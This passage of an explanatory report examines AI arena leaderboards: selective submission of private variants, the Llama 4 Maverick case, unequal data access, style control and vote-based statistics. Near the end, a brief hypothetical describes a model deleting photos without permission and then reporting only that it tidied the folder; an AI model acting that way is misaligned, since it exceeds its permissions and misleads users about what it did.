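| Publish a full list of retired models | Public list | Yes |

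Arena has adopted the recommendation about listing retired models in full, but the two that would do most against selective submission hardly at all.

Banning withdrawals would not be enough. Arena would also have to publish the unsuccessful scores. A company that withdraws a variant before Arena sends the results knows little about how the variant scored, so it gains little by withdrawing. The company makes its choice later, when it has ten scores and decides which model to release.

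There is a reasonable case against publishing everything. The study accepts that developers have good reasons to test unfinished models anonymously. If every failed experiment became public, companies might stop bringing unreleased models to Arena and pay for private tests elsewhere. Willison suggests a footnote beside each leading model that gives the number of variants tested and their scores. The footnote would not need to include code names or describe the variants, so it would reveal much less about a company's plans.

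The proposed limit of three variants would also help, though less than it may seem. If 27 equally good variants each receive 1,000 votes, the highest score will be about 22 points too high on average, compared with about 9 points for three variants. The summary of *The Leaderboard Illusion* proposes a limit of three variants "tested concurrently", which would still let a company test 27 in nine successive batches. A later passage instead proposes a limit for each model launch, which would prevent this.

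The researchers asked for equal retirement rates because they found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The share of models that had almost stopped appearing was 80% for proprietary models, 87.8% for open-weight models and 89% for open-source ones. These differences are fairly small compared with the number of unannounced retirements, which the public list now addresses.

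However, the reasons for retiring a model have become vaguer. The older rules allowed Arena to retire a model after 3,000 votes under certain conditions, such as when the same series had two newer models. The researchers criticised those conditions as too ambiguous to audit. The current rules give Arena a general right to retire models, with a few examples of when it might do so.

In the crawler's data, individual models from OpenAI and Google took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with about 3% for the most frequent model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each figure comes from a single day with 100 to 175 battles, so both are rough. Arena said it shows the best models more often because users enjoy them, and it still does so. Reweighting can keep the scores fair, but a company whose models appear more often still collects more user conversations. The current rules reserve at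 least 20% of battles for pairs of public models, so private variants may appear in up to 80%.

### A ranking based on use

In response to the study, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested looking at a different kind of ranking, from OpenRouter, in a comment that Willison quotes. OpenRouter is a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models, and it ranks the models by how much text its customers process with them. The customers are choosing tools for their own work and usually pay for them, so they have a reason to choose well. A company also can't carry a lucky score from a short private test into this ranking.

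But usage depends on price as well as quality. In April 2025 a free version of DeepSeek V3 was in fifth place, and its use had grown by 434%. Willison also points out that one very large customer could change the ranking by switching models. Arena's votes avoid both problems because its users pay nothing for either answer and a single voter has little weight.

### Judging a lead when the number of variants is secret

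Yang and Chen (2026) report in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that the number of variants behind a published score was still not public in September 2026. They propose calculating how many variants a company could have tested before its lead over a rival stopped being convincing, so that readers can assess the lead without knowing the actual number.

They start from the least favourable case, in which every variant is exactly as good as the rival and any lead is luck. They then work out how often the best of *k* such variants would lead by more than the published margin *m*. If all the scores have independent errors and the same noise *s*, this probability is

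$$P(\text{lead}>m)=1-\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi\left(\frac{m+e}{s}\right)^{k}\right]$$

Here *e* is the error in the rival's score, and Φ gives the probability that a bell-curve error is below a given value. Raising it to the power *k* gives the probability that all *k* variants fail to reach the margin, and 𝔼 averages over the rival's possible errors. The lead holds if the result is at most 5%.

To pass, a lead must be at least 1.64 standard errors with a single variant and about 2.7 with 27 independent variants. For two arena scores based on 3,000 votes each, this raises the required lead from about 15 points to about 24. With 1,000 votes each, the increase is from about 26 to about 42. Neighbouring models at the top of Arena are only about 3 points apart on average, so very few leads over the next model would pass either test.

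Yang and Chen developed the method mainly for benchmarks with fixed questions. On these benchmarks, variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so their errors are correlated and each extra variant adds less to the chance of a lucky high score. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 correlated variants need the same margin as 5 to 19 independent ones. On an arena, different voters judge each variant on different prompts, so the errors should be closer to independent and the correction should be larger.

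When they applied the method to 394 leads between neighbours on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed questions, 391 failed even assuming the company had tested only one variant. Of the few leads that passed, one no longer did with three hidden variants, while another, on a later version of the leaderboard, passed under every correction they tried. Even a lead that passes shows only that at least one of the company's variants is truly better than the rival, and that variant may not be the one it published.

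## Models tuned to please arena voters

A company that tests private variants learns which one voters like best. It can also use voters' tastes earlier, while training the model. If voters tend to prefer long, cheerful answers with headings, the company can train a model to write them. The resulting high score doesn't depend on luck or an identity leak, and more votes would only confirm it. But the score may be a poor guide to how well the model does other work, and the company may release a different model.

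### Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and reported an LMArena score of 1417, enough for second place. However, the score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta did not release.

LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version of Llama 4. Its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In *Feedback Forensics* (2025), Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues compared the experimental version with the public one, using an AI model to judge which of two answers showed more of a given trait. The experimental version was wordier and more enthusiastic, used more bold type and complimented the user more.

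LMArena then tested the released model, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The experimental version had dropped only from second to fifth under style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, so these probably explain only part of its advantage over the released model. The gap in rank exaggerates the difference, because many models' scores were only marginally apart, according to The Decoder.

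Other tests also placed the released model well below second. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research organisation was then tracking, using an index that combines many benchmarks. It did much worse on long documents. On Fiction.live's test of questions about stories, Maverick scored 28.1% at 120,000 tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arena voters had little chance of noticing this weakness because the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens of English, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

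### What Meta and LMArena said

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of the rules was not what LMArena expected. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to suit human preferences.

Meta had not completely hidden the experimental version, since both the announcement and the model's name on the leaderboard included the word "experimental". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models, but that there was no notice to readers that the result did not apply to the downloadable model. In a statement to TechCrunch, relayed by AiNews, Meta said that it often tries out several variants and had optimised this one for chat.

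Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. He said users were reporting uneven quality because some services had not yet set up the new models properly. That may explain some of the complaints, but not the difference between second and 32nd place, which came from testing two different models.

LMArena voters preferred the answers of an experimental version of Llama 4 that nobody outside Meta could use. Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a commentary in an AI newsletter, called the result "fake", which goes too far because the voters' preference was genuine.

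In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. The Decoder noted that this had come out almost immediately after the release, so the interview mainly added confirmation from a senior insider. LeCun's quoted remarks do not contradict Al-Dahle's denial, since using a different model for each benchmark doesn't require training any of them on the test questions.

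LMArena promised to update its policies after the case, and its rules for early releases now require the written confirmation described above. But the same model can still answer differently on Arena than in the developer's own product, because Arena lets developers choose the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. A developer could tell its model to be warm and use plenty of headings on Arena, then leave that instruction out of its product.

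### How a developer learns what voters like

A developer that hosts its own model for Arena receives every prompt the site sends to that model. If another company hosts the model, as often happens with open-weight models, the developer has to rely on public data or ask Arena for data. Under the rules Singh and colleagues examined, a developer could request 20% of the data from its models' battles, including the votes.

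Besides scoring models in private tests, Arena shares conversations from those tests to help developers improve their models. Testing more variants brings a developer more prompts. In the researchers' experiment, the share of prompts Cohere collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three.

Singh and colleagues estimated how much arena data different developers had received from the number of battles their models took part in:

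| Developer or group | Estimated share of the data |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together | 62.8% |
| 83 open-weight models together | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models together | 8.9% |

The rows overlap because Meta's Llama models are open-weight. The four companies' combined share was 68 times that of a group of academic and non-profit laboratories that included the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley.

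These percentages understate how many prompts a large company could see. Two models answer each prompt, so a company with 20.4% of all places in battles could have taken part in almost 41% of battles if its own models never faced each other. The percentages do not show that OpenAI or Google trained on the prompts.

Part of the inequality comes from how often the site picks each model. The researchers' crawler recorded daily peaks of 34% for models from OpenAI and Google, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for the start-up Reka. The tenfold gap between the highest and lowest peaks is too large to be mostly noise, even in small daily samples. The companies already at the top therefore get the most data to help them stay there.

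Votes are useful too, and Arena publishes some of them. A year before Maverick, the open model Llama 3 had done about as well with arena voters as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although both of those models beat it on traditional benchmarks. *VibeCheck* (2024) examined public arena battles to explain this, and found that Llama 3 was funnier, used more formatting, gave more examples and talked less about ethics, and that voters tended to favour answers with these traits.

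Findeis and colleagues measured such preferences with a number they call strength. It is positive if voters tend to choose the answer that shows more of a trait, and negative if they tend to choose the other one:

$$\text{strength} = (2p-1)\times r$$

Here *r* is the share of battles in which one answer clearly shows more of the trait, and *p* is how often the voter picks that answer. On general arena data, the three highest strengths were 0.17 for structured formatting, 0.16 for length and 0.11 for factual correctness. If one answer were clearly more structured in every battle, a strength of 0.17 would mean that the more structured answer won 58.5% of the time.

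These are correlations, as Findeis and colleagues stress. Voters may choose a long answer because it contains more useful information, in which case padding a short one wouldn't help. But a developer can easily find out whether padding helps by training two variants and testing both.

### Prompts that come back

Arenas are supposed to resist this kind of preparation because users constantly ask new questions. Singh and colleagues checked this with prompts Cohere had received. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-identical ones. Many prompts also recurred within a month, and removing these duplicates reduced each month's total by 20% on average.

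The true overlap between months may be larger, because Cohere saw only some of Arena's prompts and would have missed repeats that went to other companies.

Even so, memorising old prompts offers only a modest gain. If preparation raised a model's win rate from 50% to 70% on the 9% of prompts that are repeated, its overall win rate would rise from 50% to 51.8%, a gain of about 12 rating points. Arena also limits how many battles it counts for the most repeated prompts, which would reduce the gain further. Knowing what kinds of questions people ask is probably more useful, since it also helps with new prompts.

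The kinds of prompts change over time, so recent data is particularly useful. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A company that noticed this early could put more Russian into its training data.

A model that has left the arena can't benefit from such changes, and its absence can also distort the scores of the models that remain. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose battles shifted from one type of task to another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type but 20% on the second. If D retired halfway through, it had fought few battles on the tasks it was good at. The final ranking then placed D and another model too low, and B and the remaining model too high.

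The researchers invented these extreme win rates, so the simulation shows how retirement can distort a ranking but not how much it distorts Arena's. Even a public list of retirements doesn't solve the problem, because a retired model's old battles still link many current models to one another.

### What training on arena data achieved

To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps. The copies were meant to differ only in the share of training data that came from arena battles. The rest of the data came from Cohere's usual collection of instructions, mathematics and code.

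The researchers tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small model. The copies also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge:

| Arena data in the training mix | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
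| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes the change from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. The same change in win rate between two models on an arena would correspond to about 204 rating points. The first 30% of arena data accounts for 154 of these points, so a developer can get most of the benefit without a training set made up mostly of arena conversations.

Arena correctly objected that the experiment did not measure performance on Arena. ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so a 112% gain there does not imply a 112% gain on the live site. An AI judge may also rate some habits higher than people do, and the training could have taught the model those habits.

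The objection is a little awkward for Arena, because its team created ArenaHard as a stand-in for human votes. When LMSYS (2024) launched the test, it put agreement with human preference first among the properties a good benchmark needs. Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6% between ArenaHard and Arena's rankings. But that correlation describes models in general and could be weaker for a model whose developer trained it on this kind of prompt.

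Training on arena conversations made Cohere's small model much better at answering new prompts of the same kind, according to an AI judge. Its win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7%. With 500 prompts, chance moves a win rate by only about two percentage points, so the increase was not noise. Leading companies' models would probably gain less, because they already handle most such prompts well.

It is less certain that the improvement was specific to Arena. The researchers cite the MMLU scores, which did not improve, but MMLU mainly tests knowledge, and a short round of training on conversations would not be expected to add much knowledge. A better check would be to have people compare the three copies on real tasks from outside Arena, such as summarising company reports. If the copies trained on arena data won there too, the training had made them more useful in general.

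Arena's prompts differ from those used in other work. Its users included many software developers, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* mentions a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. A publisher choosing a model to edit books on medieval poetry would learn little from those users' votes.

### Predicting votes with AutoEval

Developers can now learn what voters like without waiting for votes. Arena already sold them its AI Evaluations, and in July 2026 it introduced AutoEval, which estimates a model's arena score in less than an hour.

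AutoEval relies on a reward model, an AI model that Arena trained on millions of past votes. It reads a prompt and an answer and produces one number, which is higher for answers that voters are more likely to prefer. To score a new model, AutoEval works in four steps:

1. It takes a real prompt and the two answers from an earlier battle.
2. It replaces one of the answers with the new model's answer to the same prompt.
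3. The reward model scores both answers, and AutoEval turns the difference into a probability that a voter would choose the new one.
4. AutoEval combines many such predictions with real votes on other models and calculates the arena score in the usual way.

The third step uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with the two answers' numbers in place of the models' strengths. If the new answer's number is 0.5 higher, its predicted chance of winning is 62%.

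*Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, an earlier method, also used arena votes to make predictions. It estimates how strong each model is on a given prompt without using the models' answers, so it has no data on a variant that has received no votes. AutoEval can still evaluate such a variant from its answers.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and predicted the scores of models released later. The predicted ranking correlated at above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. Among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when their true scores were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 apart.

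These are Arena's own results. They are impressive, but a high correlation is easier to achieve when the list contains both strong and weak models. A company comparing variants of one model has a harder task, because the variants may be only a few points apart. Arena says live votes can't separate models within 5 points of each other either.

Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist models from a large pool before a full live test. A company can then make most of its selection without live votes, as long as the variants differ enough. It could also build a similar tool from public votes and its own records, although it would have far less data than Arena.

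### Why fresh votes do not undo the tuning

AutoEval can increase how much a company gains from testing many variants and choosing the best. Testing 1,000 variants with 1,000 live votes each would take a million votes, which is hardly practical on a site shared with other companies. With AutoEval, the main expense is generating the answers.

Suppose the variants' true scores have a spread of 30 points, as in the earlier examples, and AutoEval's predictions are typically off by 10 points. If both follow bell curves, the variant with the highest predicted score among ten will truly be about 44 points better than the average variant. With 1,000 variants, the real gain is about 92 points, and the winner's predicted score will be about 10 points too high on average, because the company is more likely to pick a variant that AutoEval overrates.

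Fresh human votes remove those 10 points more completely than they would after private testing on the arena, because no votes from the selection stage remain in the score. Arena labels predicted scores as AutoEval scores and updates them once enough people have voted. Until then, a company can advertise an inflated prediction on launch day, when most people are paying attention.

Fresh votes also correct a more serious error, which can arise when a company trains a model to score well on a reward model instead of only using the reward model to compare finished variants. If the reward model overrates confident openings, for example, the trained model will learn to begin every answer with one. Human voters who find this irritating will vote against the trained model.

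But the other 92 points remain, as do real gains from private testing. Maverick's experimental version might likewise have stayed near the top however many people voted on it. The remedy in that case was to test the model Meta had actually released.

Voters' tastes change, which limits how long the tuning works. Arena describes human preferences as "a moving target" and trains its reward model on both old and recent votes. If users tire of emoticons, a model that depends on them will fall in the rankings. But a company with access to recent battles can respond with a new version, so changing tastes mostly hurt companies that get little data.

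If every company tunes its models for the same voters, the models may also become more alike. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards (2026)*, a theoretical study of how leaderboards affect what companies invest in, discusses related work by Donahue and Raghavan, who found that rewarding an ordinary win rate can push producers towards similar products, while some weighted win rates encourage them to specialise. Arena's overall score is close to an ordinary win rate, because a win counts the same whether the losing answer resembled many others or none. The effect can't have gone very far yet, since classifiers could still tell the largest companies' models apart in 2026.

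## Adjusting scores for length, formatting and tone

Voters tend to choose longer and more heavily formatted answers. With style control, Arena estimates how many points these features add to each model's score and subtracts those points.

### How style control works

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts the result of a battle from the two models' strengths alone. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* added four terms for how the two answers differ in length, headers, lists and bold text. Length is the number of tokens, and the other three are simple counts. For each feature *f*, the method divides the difference between the two answers by their sum:

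$$d=\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}$$

If answer A has 300 tokens and answer B has 100, *d* is 200/400, or 0.5. Dividing by the sum of the lengths makes the difference relative, so a gap of 20 tokens gives a *d* of 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500.

The method then rescales each *d* so that its standard deviation across all battles is 1. With *z* for these rescaled differences, the chance that A wins becomes

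$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B+\gamma_1z_1+\gamma_2z_2+\gamma_3z_3+\gamma_4z_4)}}$$

Here *s* is a model's strength, as before, and each γ is a coefficient that measures how strongly one feature is associated with winning. The computer estimates the strengths and the four coefficients together by minimizing the total penalty. If all four coefficients were zero, this would be the ordinary formula.

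The calculation can separate a model's strength from its wordiness because the length of its answers varies. Suppose A usually writes more than B, and wins 62% of battles when its answer is much longer but 55% when the answers are about equally long. The calculation attributes the 7-point difference to length and the 55% to A's strength. If A's answer were longer by the same proportion every time, votes on that pair couldn't separate the effect of length from A's strength.

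LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length. An answer one standard deviation longer therefore has *e*^0.249, or 1.28, times the odds of winning. One unit of strength equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, rating points, so the coefficient equals about 43 points. Between two equally strong models, the one whose answer is that much longer should win about 56% of decisive votes.

Suppose A wins 60% of its battles with B, a lead of 70 points, and its answers are one unit longer on average. Style control subtracts 43 points, leaving a lead of 27, so it predicts that A would win about 54% of battles if both models wrote answers of the same length and formatting. The post doesn't give the size of a unit, but if the standard deviation of *d* were 0.3, an answer one unit longer would be nearly twice as long as the other.

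The formatting coefficients were much smaller, and they depended on whether length was also in the calculation:

| Feature | Coefficient with length included | Points per unit | Coefficient without length | Points per unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | | |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 | 19 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 | 8 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 | 10 |

Long answers usually contain more lists, so a calculation that ignores length attributes part of length's effect to the lists. The individual coefficients therefore do not reliably predict what would happen if a developer added lists to a model's answers and changed nothing else.

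### How the ranking changed

LMSYS wanted to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than many users expected. Style control moved both in the expected direction. These are some of the ranks before and after the adjustment, with ties allowed:

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| claude-3-5-sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
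| llama-3.1-405b | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| claude-3-opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The post lists Llama-3.1-405B among the models that rose substantially, but it gained only one place on hard prompts and none overall. Claude 3 Opus rose mainly because of its plain layout. Adjusting for length alone moved it from 16th to 14th, while adjusting for formatting alone moved it to eighth.

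*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena's leaderboard has used style control by default since May 2025. Most visitors therefore see adjusted scores first. But Arena went back to scores without style control on its web-search leaderboard in August 2025, because it had noticed that style affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat.

### Emoji and emotional tone

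In April 2025, the month of the dispute over Llama 4, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. It counts emoji and sorts answers into five levels of tone, from very negative to very positive. LMArena had noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive and wanted to know whether this improved their ranks.

Tone is harder to measure than the number of headers, because a person or a program has to decide whether an answer is positive or very positive. Tone can also depend on how good the answer is. If one model writes "Here's the fix, and your program should now run" and the other apologises for not finding the error, the first answer is more positive because it solved the problem. Arena acknowledged that positive tone and quality might be correlated.

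Arena planned to add sentiment control to every leaderboard category. But when Huang, Wang and colleagues copied Arena's style control in 2026, they used only the original four features.

### What voters on other platforms reward

Arena calculated its coefficients from its own voters' choices in 2024. Three other platforms have since made similar calculations with different voters. All three found that longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to win, though they differ on which feature matters most.

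The largest study, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analysed 137,113 decisive votes on French-language answers from 116 models. The votes came from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. (Zilinskas works for Compar:IA.) When the study adjusted only for formatting, one unit more bold text raised the odds of winning by 19%, or about 30 rating points. Headers raised the odds by 9%, lists by 7% and emoji by 3.5%, while code blocks had no clear effect.

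They then added length and several measures of language, using the 127,092 votes with complete data. The figure for bold text fell to 11%. Varied vocabulary, measured as the share of different words within each stretch of 50 tokens, had a stronger association with winning than any formatting feature did. A one-unit increase was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning (interval 14.9% to 18.9%), or about 27 points. Arena does not adjust for vocabulary. Varied vocabulary was nearly unrelated to length. It isn't necessarily a sign of elegant writing, since technical terms also make vocabulary more varied.

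RSI Arena is much smaller. Ten AI models each trained an assistant from the same base model, and people compared these assistants, along with one NVIDIA had trained from it, at a conference and online. After the first round, each AI model received the votes on its own assistant and had three days to improve it for a second round. Huang, Wang and colleagues fitted the four style coefficients separately for each round.

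The table gives the change in the odds of winning for one unit more of each feature, with 95% intervals where the studies report them:

| Platform | Votes used | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Not stated | +28% | +3% | +2% | +2% |
| Compar:IA, 2026 | 127,092 | +8% (6 to 11) | +2% | +7% | +11% (9 to 14) |
| RSI Arena, first round | 795 | +18% (−4 to 45) | +34% (13 to 62) | −1% (−17 to 19) | +25% (3 to 56) |
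| RSI Arena, second round | 1,096 | +48% (27 to 75) | +25% (7 to 44) | +12% (−2 to 29) | −1% (−15 to 18) |

Compar:IA's figures can't be compared in size with the others, because the study rescaled raw differences instead of relative ones and adjusted for more features. The order of the features can still be compared. Length was clearly the most important on Chatbot Arena, but bold text mattered more than length on Compar:IA. Compar:IA's intervals are probably too narrow, because the data don't show which votes came from the same person.

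The individual coefficients were unstable across the two RSI rounds. Bold text seemed to matter a lot in the first round and not at all in the second, while the coefficient for length more than doubled. Yet an answer one unit ahead on all four features had an advantage of 118 points in the first round and 126 in the second. The features' combined effect can therefore be estimated from the votes much more reliably than the effect of each feature.

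The corresponding figure for Chatbot Arena is 56 points. The two figures may not be comparable, because a standard deviation in length may have been larger on RSI Arena, where one first-round assistant typically wrote 61 tokens and another 519. RSI Arena's voters therefore didn't necessarily care twice as much about style.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the third platform, SEAL Showdown. Users chat with a model of their choice and occasionally compare its answer with another model's. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% of the time when 2,000 tokens longer. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, from first place to fourth. The report gives no coefficients or total number of votes.

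Scale AI also adjusted for how long each answer took to load and found that users tended to prefer the slower one. The company suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but notes that some unmeasured difference between the answers could explain the result.

### Longer answers may simply be better

The calculation could produce a coefficient of 0.249 for length if voters simply enjoyed long answers, whatever was in them. Style control would then remove a bias. But it could produce the same coefficient if voters cared only about completeness and longer answers won more often because they were usually more complete. In that case, style control would lower models' scores for being thorough.

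The 43 points for length probably reflect both a liking for length itself and the useful content that usually comes with it. Suppose the first accounts for 20 points and the second for 23. Style control then subtracts 23 points too many from any model that writes one unit more than its rivals. It also gives developers a reason to make their models' answers very short, because a model that cuts one unit of pure padding loses 20 points' worth of votes but gains 43 points from the adjustment.

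In the first round of RSI Arena, a fifth of the answers from the assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had fewer than 150 characters. Style control raised the assistant's score by 91 points, but it still finished last. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then retrained it using the voters' feedback, and the assistant's typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508.

After the retraining, the gap between the model's style-adjusted score and that of NVIDIA's assistant shrank from 207 points to 35. Style control should have cancelled most of the benefit if the extra length had been only a matter of style, so the longer answers were probably more useful. But the retraining may also have improved other things, and an adjustment that values each extra unit of length equally may not work well for such a large change.

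Adjusted scores can also be a poor guide to which model people will prefer in practice. In an extra set of 65 battles, NVIDIA's assistant beat the one trained by GPT-6 Astra 39 times and lost 18 times. Their adjusted scores for the second round were almost equal, at 1,054 and 1,061, though those scores leave out battles with web search, which were about a third of the extra battles. Users would see the assistants' actual answers, not answers of equal length and formatting, and would probably prefer NVIDIA's.

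On his personal blog, Liu (2026) tried to separate style from quality by looking at evenly matched models. He used about 98,000 battles from a collection that LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* dates to between April and July 2025. He predicted the winner from eleven features, such as word count and number of headers. Given a random winning answer and a random losing answer, his model scored the winner higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In battles between models with similar overall win rates, the figure fell to 58.5%, and the coefficient for word count fell by 76%.

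Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched, but a result of 58.5% is too weak to support that. Two models can also be equally good overall while one gives the better answer to a particular question, and that answer may be longer because it is better. Style control has the same weakness, because its strength terms account for differences in overall model quality but not for differences in answer quality within a single battle.

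Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether style control makes a ranking agree more closely with benchmarks that don't use votes, as it should if it mainly removes bias. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered agreement with all seven benchmarks. For instance, the correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index across 38 models fell from 0.717 to 0.703. It fell to 0.635 when they also adjusted for length and language.

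The differences between the unadjusted and formatting-adjusted rankings could all be due to chance. The seven benchmarks are also not independent evidence, since they test many of the same models, and some of the models that moved most were missing from the index. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted ranking more believable, but their expectations come from other tests and from the models' reputations.

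An arena could settle much of this by randomly showing voters the same answer with or without formatting and comparing how often each version wins. Length is harder to test because padding or trimming an answer changes what it says. LMSYS planned randomised trials in 2024, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending this kind of experiment in September 2026.

### One adjustment for many different tasks

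A single coefficient assumes that a feature helps equally on every prompt. The French votes suggest otherwise. This is how one unit more bold text or code blocks changed the odds of winning on different tasks:

| Task | Bold text | Code blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | +39% | −2% |
| Summarising | +35% | −5% |
| Programming | +28% | +13% |
| Writing | +15% | −6% |
| Translation | −12% | +23% |

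Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the prompts by keywords and call the results exploratory. The negative figure for bold text in translation could be due to chance. But code blocks do appear to help in programming and hurt in ordinary writing, although their overall effect was close to zero. An adjustment based on the overall effect would barely correct for either.

With length and language controlled for, one more unit of bold text raised the odds by 15.8% when people voted after a single question, but by only 3.1% when they had asked at least one more. People may rely less on layout once they have seen how each model handles a follow-up. The two groups of conversations could also differ in other ways, since users decide whether to continue.

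Each extra unit of length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers and 6.3% among longer ones. Arena's use of relative length differences should reduce this gap, because 100 extra tokens then count as a large difference between short answers and a small one between long answers.

### What style control leaves untouched

Style control removes only the estimated effects of the features it measures. If extra headings no longer raise a model's score, its developer can train it to sound warmer or more confident instead. Enthusiasm and compliments may partly explain why the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick stayed near the top under style control.

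Developers can find voters' habits in the votes. One of the AI models in RSI Arena concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its assistant's instructions and training answers to encourage longer responses. A company with far more votes could look for a habit that Arena doesn't measure.

Arena can keep adjusting for more features, but each adjustment may remove credit for real quality along with bias. A confident tone gives a model an undeserved advantage when its answer is wrong, but it is appropriate when the answer is well supported. Scale AI's adjustment for loading time has a similar drawback. In its data, versions of Claude that spent longer thinking did better on difficult prompts, so subtracting points for slowness may remove some of the benefit of that thinking.

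Style control also does not make battles blind again, because voters still see the original answers, including any clues to which model wrote them. The calculation has no term for loyalty to a company, so most of the points a model gains from loyal voters remain in its estimated strength and appear to reflect quality.

Style control also doesn't prevent selective submission. A company that tests ten variants can still publish the one with the highest adjusted score. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, and half the variance comes from length and formatting. If style control removes that half perfectly, the standard deviation falls to 21 points. With 1,000 votes per variant, the total gain from choosing the best falls from about 49 points to 37, but the part due to luck rises from about 6 points to 8 because the variants' true scores are closer together.

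### Showing both rankings

These weaknesses matter less if readers can see both the original and the adjusted rankings. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the two side by side and stating what the adjustment removes. The original ranking is the better guide for someone who will read the answers in a chat window that displays bold text and headings. The adjusted one may be more useful to a company that will send the answers as plain text messages.

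The difference between the original and adjusted rankings also shows how much formatting a model uses. In the French data, adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from third to 24th, so its high original rank depended heavily on features that go with formatting. Across all the models, the correlation between the change in score and the amount of formatting was −0.98. The change is very little evidence of whether the formatting helped readers, so voters weren't necessarily wrong to prefer Mistral Large.

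Despite the large changes in rank, the two rankings predicted different winners in only 5.3% of the French battles. But Arena and Compar:IA both show the adjusted ranking by default, and readers who look only at that ranking may not know that a different model leads the unadjusted one.

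## What preference votes reveal about a model's dispositions

Arena votes can support conclusions about a model's character, such as that a popular model is honest or that an unpopular one refuses too much, but only under conditions that ordinary battles rarely meet.

### When a vote is evidence of a disposition

Five things have to be true:

1. The prompt brings the disposition out. A request for a pasta recipe gives a model little opportunity to flatter anyone.
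2. The voter can see it. If a model deletes photos without permission and then reports that it has tidied the folder, the voter may know only about the tidy folder.
3. It affects votes in a known direction. If as many voters dislike flattery as enjoy it, a flattering model wins as often as a blunt one.
4. The model in the battle behaves like the one people use. Arena voters judged a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta never released.
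5. Nothing else explains the result. A model that flatters may also be more accurate or use more headings.

The fourth condition can fail even when the model is the same, because its instructions may differ. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues gave each of five models five personas and had models judge how well the answers fitted a stated set of values. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the choice of model for 21%. A different system prompt on an arena could therefore greatly change a model's apparent character.

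The first three conditions depend on the disposition:

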